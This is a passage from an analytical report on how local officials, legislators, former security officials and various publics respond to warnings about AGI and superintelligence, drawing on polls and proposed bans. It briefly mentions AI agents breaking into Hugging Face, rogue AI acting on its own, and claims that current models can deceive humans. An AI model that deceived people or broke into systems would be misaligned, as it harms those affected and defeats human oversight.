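A county commissioner, a backbench member of parliament and a retired general all have more influence than most people, but none of them runs an AI company or would be held responsible if China got ahead. They should hear opportunity in AGI warnings if elite standing alone is the cause, but sound more like the public if the duty to beat a rival is what matters. In the worked example, an official who no longer bears the consequences of falling behind favours stopping, as the citizen does.

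### What local officials expected

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected members of American county, municipal and township governments before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew both samples at random from places with more than 1,000 residents. The officials rated how AI would change their community and the country between 2025 and 2050, and said whether the government should regulate AI and which of 15 federal policies would help.

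Most of the officials surveyed expected AI to cause problems. Across the two waves, 83% thought it would increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 53% expected a weaker American democracy. About half (48%) expected fewer local jobs, and 17% expected more. Their hopes were mainly for innovation, which 62% thought AI would speed up, and for transport and infrastructure (51%). More than half (56%) thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely. An official could take that as a reason to hurry or to slow down, and respondents were not asked which.

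| View (% of local officials) | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56 | 74 |
| The same, Democrats only | 75 | 84 |
| The same, Republicans only | 43 | 68 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37 | 22 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35 | 55 |

Each wave questioned different people, so it is unknown how many individuals changed their minds. Support for regulation rose even though the 2023 sample was slightly more Republican than the 2022 one. With the 2022 party mix, support in 2023 would have been about 75%. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of what AI would do but differed more over what the government should do about it. Among the officials, 80% wanted stricter data privacy rules and 72% wanted rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but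 58% opposed a universal basic income.

By 2023, only 22% of these officials expected a good outcome in the long run, which is much closer to the public's answer than to AI experts' on a somewhat different question Pew asked a year later. The officials' sex does not explain their pessimism, since nearly three-quarters of them were men, who are usually more hopeful about AI than women.

The local officials' pessimism counts against the idea that standing alone breeds enthusiasm, but only at a modest level of standing. A township supervisor has much less power than a senator, and 57% of the officials thought their government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. About half did not feel informed enough to make such decisions, so their pessimism could still be due to ignorance, as the knowledge explanation holds. But better educated officials were more worried about surveillance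 and more hopeful about innovation, so education did not make them less worried in general. Hatz and colleagues did not ask about extinction or a slowdown, and their second survey wave ended in June 2023, three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Congress

On 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders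 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors based their case on the AI companies' own statements. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop or delay development if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Sanders and President Trump were responding to much the same warnings, but the day before the sponsors unveiled the bill's full text, Trump declared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

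The bill would ban more than its name suggests, because it covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Amodei says current models can already do this, so a strict regulator might apply the ban to products people use every day. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs.

Few legislators have gone as far. The bill has one sponsor in the Senate and one in the House, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked for "basic inspections and safety standards" agreed with Beijing. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a milder bill with sponsors from both parties, relies on voluntary guidelines, according to Common Dreams. Some employees of AI companies did endorse the ban, including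 Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the present course will most likely end in existential catastrophe.

Legislators choose whether to sponsor a bill, so votes are a better guide to the views of a whole chamber. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators had many reasons, including states' rights and the protection of children, and few mentioned superintelligence. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Within three months of the Senate vote, however, a House member introduced a bill to "sustain American leadership" in AI and suspend some state laws. Congress Docket's *American Artificial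 Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) shows that the bill was referred to a dozen committees.

Some members of Congress see competition over AI as a source of danger. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects politicians' statements from the summer of 2025. One speaker suggests that the race to be first in AI may be "the race to be the first to lose control". Another asks what would happen if China or Russia lost control of their own systems. Both are concerned with rivals, but they treat a rival's AI as a danger to everyone, including the rival. The collection is weak evidence of how common such views are, since Yudkowsky and Soares picked statements that supported their case.

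### British parliamentarians

The largest group of legislators to sign a warning about AI is in Britain. In December 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, began asking parliamentarians to sign a short statement. The statement says that scientists and AI company leaders have called the risk of extinction a global priority, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. It also praises specialised AI for boosting growth, medicine and public services, so a legislator can sign it while seeing most AI as an opportunity and superintelligence as a danger.

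In spring 2026, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* named 44 MPs (about 7% of the House of Commons), 44 members of the House of Lords (between 5% and 6%) and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures (11% of their combined membership). These three legislatures have the least power over AI policy.

| Party | MPs on the list | Seats won in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
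| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Alliance and SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 3 | 67% |

Fifteen of the 20 MPs elected for the small parties had signed, against 29 of the 604 elected for the three large ones. The role explanation predicts a difference in this direction, because a Plaid Cymru MP will never have to explain as prime minister why Britain fell behind. But there are other possible reasons, since most of these parties are on the left and distrust large companies anyway, and one enthusiast in a group of four MPs can bring in the rest. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, has been especially active. In *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, Davies (2026) reported in November that he would open that debate.

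Many MPs who have not signed may never have considered the question, so a low share of signers does not mean that the rest disagree. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza (2026) reports that ControlAI held more than 160 meetings with politicians, and that about 48.5% of those who were not already supporters signed afterwards. If somebody briefed every MP, the share signing would probably fall between 7% and about half. The upper figure assumes that MPs who ignored ControlAI's invitation are as open to persuasion as those who accepted it, which is unlikely. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on the draft, so the article's praise for the campaign deserves somewhat less weight.

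Fewer people signed when the request was stronger. On 11 September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, about 5% of the two Houses together, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. It adds that bills of this type very rarely become law. The government called the bill the wrong approach.

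Former ministers are useful for testing the role explanation. In November 2023 Viscount Camrose, then Britain's minister for AI, said the government would not legislate on AI in the short term because heavy rules might hold the industry back. In 2026 he was among the supporters of a ControlAI statement calling for binding rules. His party had lost power by then, but AI had also become much more capable, so leaving office may not be the only reason his position changed. In opposition, Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful models, but two years after it won the 2024 election, the statement's supporters were still asking it to keep that promise.

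Ministers also hear from different people. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, which concentrated on backbenchers. If ministers sound keener on AI, the people they meet could be as much the cause as their duties. The lack of serving ministers on the list isn't evidence of what they believe, since a minister has to support government policy in public or resign.

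Not all parliamentarians without office hear danger in AGI warnings. In July 2026 the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The committee's members worried that Britain would get too little advanced AI. A similar ControlAI campaign in Germany, which started much later, had named only one member of the Bundestag, Matthias Mieves, by April 2026.

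### Whether voters explain it

Legislators have to win elections, and most of the public wants AI development to slow down. They might sign warnings because their voters are worried, whether or not they privately see AGI as dangerous.

When Sanders unveiled his bill six weeks before the midterm elections, he told Semafor that candidates had "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). In a Senate speech in December, he told Congress to listen to the American people, who had just passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Voters who object to a data centre near their home may not care about superintelligence, but a politician who wants to ban it can still cite their votes. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we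 owe voters of this generation* (2025) makes a similar appeal to British politicians.

Pressure from voters does not seem to have been the main reason British politicians signed ControlAI's statement. Peers, who are unelected, signed at nearly the same rate as MPs, whereas MPs should have signed at a much higher rate if fear of voters had been decisive. The comparison is imperfect, because ControlAI chose whom to approach, and peers may have had more free time and less to fear from their party managers. The group's British supporters also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten of the 125 signatures it had by May 2026. Most of the signatures came before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, when few voters were asking their MPs about superintelligence.

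Voters probably matter more in the United States, where data centres were on the ballot, but even there they can't account for everything. Sanders won a six-year term in 2024 and does not face an election until 2030. Republican voters are worried about AI too, but Republican legislators have mostly stayed away from Sanders's bill.

### Officials who left security posts

Retired security officials are a better test than legislators of whether people's roles shape how they respond to AGI warnings. They know the competition frame from experience, but they answer to neither voters nor a president.

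Des Browne, Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, leads the parliamentarians' campaign with the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. He thinks nobody can win the race, because whoever came first would lose control too, so he is not asking his country to accept second place for the sake of safety. In the worked example, this removes the official's r, even for someone still in office, because falling behind does no harm if the rival gains nothing by leading. Vance's worry about China refusing to pause assumes that China could control what it built.

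Several former American security officials have signed warnings about AI. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2011, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who left the British government in 2025, asked Britain to lead the way towards such a pause.

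Four other former officials endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with varying enthusiasm. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on nuclear arms control in Obama's White House, and R.P. Eddy, a former National Security Council staff member, strongly supported it. Suzanne Spaulding, who ran infrastructure protection at the Department of Homeland Security, said the issue demanded attention but readers need not agree with the book's prediction. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, doubted that AI would lead to extinction but added that his doubt might be a "failure of imagination". His willingness to consider global limits is more surprising than Wolfsthal's because, as the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he was responsible for getting the armed forces to adopt AI.

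Another explanation is that these people always held this view and can now say so. The evidence favours this for some of them. Eddy and Richard Clarke published a book in 2017 about experts whose warnings go unheeded, with a chapter on Yudkowsky and AI, and Wolfsthal has spent his career trying to limit dangerous weapons. Mullen and Rice left their security posts before AGI was a serious topic in government, so there is no earlier opinion to compare with their present one.

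Browne's record on nuclear weapons shows how hard it is to tell whether a former official has changed his mind or become freer to speak. As defence secretary in 2007, he defended the renewal of Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear force. In 2013, out of office, he argued that Trident was no longer central to the country's security. The post seems to explain only part of this shift, because he already held some of the later view in 2008, when he went to Geneva as defence secretary to offer British help with nuclear disarmament. The difference matters for policy because officials' private advice may be more cautious than their speeches if a post changes only what they say in public, whereas a post that changes what they believe will affect both.

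The signatories are also a very small share of the thousands of living people who have held senior security posts in the United States and Britain. Some former officials have moved towards the industry. Paul Nakasone, who ran the National Security Agency until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board a few months later. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, still wanted to beat China four years after leaving office, and in January 2025 he wrote an article with Amodei on how the United States could keep its lead in AI.

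Jake Sullivan is probably the most informative case, because AI was already a central concern of the job when he was national security adviser. Three days before he left the White House in January 2025, he told reporters that the next few years would decide both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. Since leaving, he has continued to oppose selling advanced chips to China, so his concern with America's lead has outlasted his time in office.

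## How fear of AI varies between and within publics

Most people who answer opinion polls don't run AI companies and aren't responsible for beating China. They may want a slowdown because they expect to gain little from AI. If so, people in countries and social classes that expect to share in the gains should hear more opportunity in AGI warnings than people in those that don't. This section starts with the American average because it depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

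### What Americans said in September 2026

Politico published its poll of more than 2,000 adults on 16 September, eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw a very small chance or none. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives the first figure as 63%. Only 26% shared Michael Burry's and Jensen Huang's suspicion that AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt.

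Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% answered "not so much". People seem to believe these leaders about the danger but trust them on little else, though many may have believed in the danger long before any executive mentioned it.

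Other polls produce very different numbers. The Argument, a political magazine, polled 3,008 voters in May and June 2026, and YouGov asked about technology in general in February and March. The table compares their results with those of Quinnipiac and Politico.

| What respondents said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
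| At least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Human extinction caused by AI is likely | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity | September 2026 | 17% |

The Hugging Face break-in came between the earlier and later polls and may explain part of the difference. But the polls' different wording alone could produce much of it, since a person can call a 5% risk moderate and still say extinction is unlikely.

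People also use "likely" loosely. In an older YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Careless answers also inflate the share of people who appear to hold extreme views, especially in polls of online volunteers. In 2022 Pew found that 12% of such volunteers under 30 claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. If Politico polled online volunteers, as many commercial pollsters do, some of the 17% who were almost certain of doom may not have meant it.

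The best evidence on pace comes from AP-NORC, because NORC draws its panel at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September said "too fast", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before Coxon or Amodei asked for a slowdown, and the September warnings don't seem to have raised the figure. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71% saying "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and about six in ten voters told Fox News in the spring that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September.

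How strict a slowdown people want depends on the options they are offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who will accept a pause apparently prefer something milder when it is offered. AIPI, which campaigns for regulation, tested several framings in June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) and found that voters preferred compulsory safeguards to both a ban and no rules.

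In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful AI development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, but the wording favored that answer because few people describe themselves as careless. However the question is worded, only a small share want AI to go faster, and in the AP-NORC poll it was 8%.

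### Which danger people mean

People who want AI to slow down may be worried about unemployment, electricity bills, fraud or extinction. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. In a YouGov poll in early 2026, 84% worried about technology's effect on misinformation, twice as many as worried about the end of the human race. Fear of rogue AI is still common. CBS News found in mid-September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

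Jobs are a more immediate concern. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. Fewer than half said so about competing with China. The Associated Press quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who fears for his own job and imagines "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" running up and down I-35.

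Fear of extinction hasn't made AI a priority for most voters. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought extinction by AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. People who acted on a belief that AI would probably kill everyone would surely rank it higher. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the results for the magazine, worried that only a crisis would change this.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which dangers would move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Respondents had to choose between messages, so they could not call everything important, as they could on a rating scale.

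Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

Their result fits the distance explanation in one respect, since people responded most to losses they could picture in their own families. But the evidence is limited, because respondents judged which messages would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, and nobody checked whether they did. In a forced choice, some message also has to come last, so extinction could come last and still move many people. Two of the paper's four contributors work for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public on AI, and a third works for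 a campaign agency. The test also took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, which, according to Emily Forlini, made rogue AI much easier to picture.

### Countries that expect more from AI

If expected gains make people hopeful, the most hopeful countries should be those where people think AI will improve their lives, and survey results broadly fit this. In 2024 Ipsos found that 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About three-quarters or more of respondents in Nigeria and India were willing to trust AI, compared with about two-thirds in China and about four in ten in Britain and the United States.

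People in the hopeful countries also report already getting more out of AI. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria use AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, against 58% worldwide. A free medical opinion or English lesson is worth more to someone who could not otherwise get one, so the gains from AI may seem more immediate in Lagos or Lucknow than in Ohio.

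Pew surveyed 25 countries in early 2025 and found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a share that only Italy matched. Americans were this concerned even though their country is home to most of the leading AI companies and would collect much of their profit. South Korea, another rich country, had the lowest share, at 16%. South Korean companies make many of the memory chips that AI needs, so the public there may feel that it shares in the gains. If Americans don't feel this way about OpenAI or Nvidia, then attitudes depend much more on whether people think the gains will reach them than on how much their country gains in total.

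India shows that hope and fear can rise together. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points there, more than in any other country surveyed, while excitement rose by two. Many educated Indians work in software and customer support, which AI may automate. Their closeness to AI probably helps them see both its benefits and the threat to their jobs. Worldwide, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose to 59% in 2025, but 52% were nervous. Americans were more nervous, at 63% in an Ipsos poll that RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* discussed in early 2026, though the same share expected to use AI tools more in future.

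Several other differences between these countries could produce the same pattern, including recent growth. A Chinese person of 50 has seen technology and living standards rise together throughout their life, while many Americans remember factories closing. Nigeria doesn't fit this explanation, because income per person there was lower in 2023 than ten years earlier.

Trust in government is a stronger rival explanation. In the surveys Stanford HAI compiled, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. Pew, asking a different question, found 44% in the United States and 89% in India. Singapore helps to separate trust from poverty and growth because it is richer per head than the United States, yet more than 80% of its people trust the government to regulate AI and it is among the countries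 most optimistic about the technology. But Singaporeans may also expect their government to share out the gains. In that case, trust makes them think they are more likely to benefit from AI, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

Sampling also makes countries hard to compare. Most global surveys recruit people online, and Ipsos warns that its respondents in countries such as China and India are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. In Nigeria, where perhaps half of adults are not online, an internet survey misses most of the people least likely to benefit from AI. Comparing urban professionals in these countries with a cross-section of Americans partly compares classes, and the gap between countries would shrink if surveys included more rural people. Pew, which interviews people face to face in poorer countries, found that only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about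 AI, compared with around half of Americans, and people who have barely heard of AI have not weighed warnings about AGI.

Countries also differ in how readily people agree with survey statements. In the Ipsos data, Indonesians agree with nearly every statement about AI, hopeful or not, while Japanese respondents agree with few. A single figure for a country's "excitement" therefore partly reflects its people's general tendency to agree.

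In China people may also hold back criticism. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg tested this in 2019 with list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements they agree with but not which ones. Support for the government was about 25 points lower than when people answered openly. Beijing promotes AI as a national project, so some respondents may think it unwise to express doubts about it. If China's 83% were overstated by as much, the true figure would be 58%, still well above the American 39%. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment didn't ask anyone to criticise the government, and people in China and India still gave safety low priority, which is another reason to think the difference is real.

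The international evidence supports the distance explanation only loosely. People in hopeful countries report more benefits from AI, but trust in government follows nearly the same pattern. Nearly all the questions were about AI products and regulation, and few pollsters have asked people in Lagos or Shanghai about extinction.

### Income, education and shares

Comparing Americans with one another largely removes the effect of differences between governments. Quinnipiac University (2025) found in April 2025 that people on lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat and people on higher incomes as a benefit. Trippenbach and colleagues report that a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland also found more concern in lower income groups, as well as among women.

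Attitudes to AI vary less consistently with education. An NBC News poll, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted in March, found that negative views of AI were less common among more educated people, but NORC found graduates about as likely as less educated people to expect AI to make society worse. Graduates may like AI better without being more hopeful about its effect on society.

Polls on AI seldom ask about share ownership, the most direct measure of a stake, so its effect is hard to separate from that of income. About six in ten Americans own shares, but the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of the total value. Most other shareholders own too little for it to outweigh their other worries. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker earning $50,000 a year has $50,000 in a pension fund, a third of it in AI companies, and an AI boom doubles the value of those shares. The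 worker gains about $16,700, but a one-in-three chance of spending a year out of work would cancel that gain. This may be why a pension saver can own part of Nvidia and still want AI to slow down.

Age partly fits the same reasoning. In the NBC poll, AI's net favourability (the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one) was −44 among voters aged 18 to 34 and +2 among men over 50. Older men tend to have more savings and fewer working years to lose. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also describes growing worry about jobs among the young. But in May, CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, the reverse of Quinnipiac's result in March. Fox News also found people over 65 more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast.

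In YouGov's poll of early 2026, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, against 41% of all adults. This group should have more to gain from AI than anyone else in a general poll, though it includes former employees and people with ordinary office jobs, many of whom may own nothing that AI would make valuable. Still, having more to gain seems to improve people's opinion of AI without doing much to reduce their fear of extinction.

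Narrow self-interest explains less of the fear of AI than we might expect. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 people in October 2025 and found that 48.6% saw AI as risky for society, while 34.7% saw it as risky for the average American. Most of the worried public is therefore worried for other people or for the country. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in voting since the early 1980s, when Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet showed that Americans' votes follow their view of the national economy more closely than their own finances.

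The explanation could still hold in a modified form, in which people consider who will gain and whether the division is fair. According to TechRadar's report on the May Economist/YouGov poll, the public expected high earners and technology giants to benefit and low-paid workers to be at risk. Someone who expects that outcome could object to it even if their own job is secure.

Concern about AI varies much more between individuals than between demographic groups. When Clearer Thinking measured 16 worries about AI, demographic traits together explained only 8% of the variation in people's overall concern. Two people of the same age, sex and income can easily differ more in their concern about AI than the average rich person and the average poor person do.

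### The votes on data centres

Local votes on data centres let people act on their views about who gains from AI. A finished centre employs few people for its size, and most of the profit goes to companies and shareholders elsewhere, while the neighbours bear the burdens. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, while Bernie Sanders cited 47. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B.

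This is what the distance explanation predicts when the burdens are local and the benefits are elsewhere. The reasons people give also fit. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and the most common objections were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition in the summer, with 49% against new data centres in their area, 21% in favour and 30% taking neither side.

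The votes are weaker evidence of fear of AI than their number suggests. Campaigners put measures on the ballot where opposition is already organised, so the 41 measures are not a representative sample of the country. Voters also often reject landfills, prisons and wind farms near their homes, so opposition to a nearby data centre doesn't necessarily show fear of AI. Local benefits don't always win support either. Loudoun County in Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres and gets more than a third of its general revenue from them, yet in 2025 its supervisors began requiring a public hearing before companies could build new ones. Many residents wanted fewer data centres even though the revenue had lowered their taxes.

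Some politicians connect local complaints about data centres to global fears about AI. William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a Michigan seat in the US House partly by campaigning on fears about data centres, according to Common Dreams. After Coxon's resignation, he called for a pause on AI models and data centre construction, arguing that even a 5% chance of something like a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy was too high. Voters who agreed with him about their electricity bills would then hear a warning about catastrophe from someone they already trusted.

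### Low trust in companies and government

Americans may want a slowdown because they distrust the people in charge, whatever they expect to gain from AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, which is more than the share who expected harm in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people ranked AI companies fourth among those who should decide how AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists.

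Distrust of government has not stopped people from wanting more AI regulation. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, 65% said the government had done too little. People seem to prefer a weak regulator to none. That also explains why 86% favour independent safety standards even if they slow development.

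Trippenbach and colleagues offer an explanation that combines trust with class. They point out that richer people have more confidence in institutions generally, because the system appears to work for them, and suggest that poorer people see AI as one more part of a system that doesn't work for them. On this view, low income leads to fear of AI by way of distrust, whereas on the distance explanation it makes people cautious because they expect little from AI.

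The same person can easily both distrust AI companies and doubt they will benefit from AI, since somebody who distrusts OpenAI will not expect it to share its profits. Pollsters could tell a random half of respondents about a guaranteed AI dividend, like the one Alaska has paid every eligible resident each year from its oil fund since 1982, and then ask everyone how fast AI development should go. If people are wary because they don't expect to benefit, those who read about the dividend should be more willing to continue development. If they are wary because of distrust, most of those who read about it would not believe the promise and would answer like the rest.

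### Cues from party leaders

People also form opinions on unfamiliar subjects by listening to politicians they support. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that the public tends to follow when leaders of both parties agree and divides when they disagree, especially among people who pay attention to politics. President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax in September, so if politicians' views were decisive, his voters should have been far less worried than Kamala Harris's 2024 voters.

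Trump voters were only a little less worried than Harris voters that AI could destroy humanity. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate chance of it, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. The gap between parties is wider on other questions, and the table compares seven of them. The second and third rows use Politico's data to compare Harris and Trump voters, and the fourth compares liberals with conservatives.

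| View (%) | Democratic side | Republican side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June 2025) | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity (September 2026) | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| AI development should pause (September 2026) | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (September 2026) | 61 | 44 | 17 |
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | 76 | 54 | 22 |
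| The risks of AI are very serious (September 2026) | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (summer 2026) | 77 | 53 | 24 |

The figures that are not from Politico's poll come from Labow, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reposts Pew's text, and two YouGov articles, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

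The parties differ less over how dangerous AI might be than over what to do about it, and local officials showed the same pattern in 2022 and 2023. An exception is the question on "very serious" risks, which YouGov asked between 18 and 21 September, after a week of dismissals from Trump. Politico had published its poll by 16 September, so many of its respondents may have answered before they heard him. His remarks could have widened the gap between the parties in those few days, but we can't tell from these polls because they asked different questions.

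The longer trend fits cues or partisan trust better than it fits the prize. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI, but by June 2025 the two were level. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* shows that confidence in AI has fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats since late 2024 and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. The conservative figure has barely changed since, while the liberal one has risen by 19 points. Control of the White House changed parties in those years, but the parties' relative incomes and job prospects did not reverse. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement are also one of the few groups in which a majority (57%) trusts the government to regulate AI. Partisans similarly become more optimistic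 about the economy when their side takes office.

Cues from party leaders still explain little of the public's overall fear. If every Harris voter had adopted the views of Trump voters, 60% would still have seen at least a moderate chance of catastrophe. Among Republicans, 54% thought AI was developing too fast while their president told them the opposite. Democratic leaders did not create the fear either, since few of them had talked about superintelligence before September and Sanders's bill had one sponsor in each chamber.

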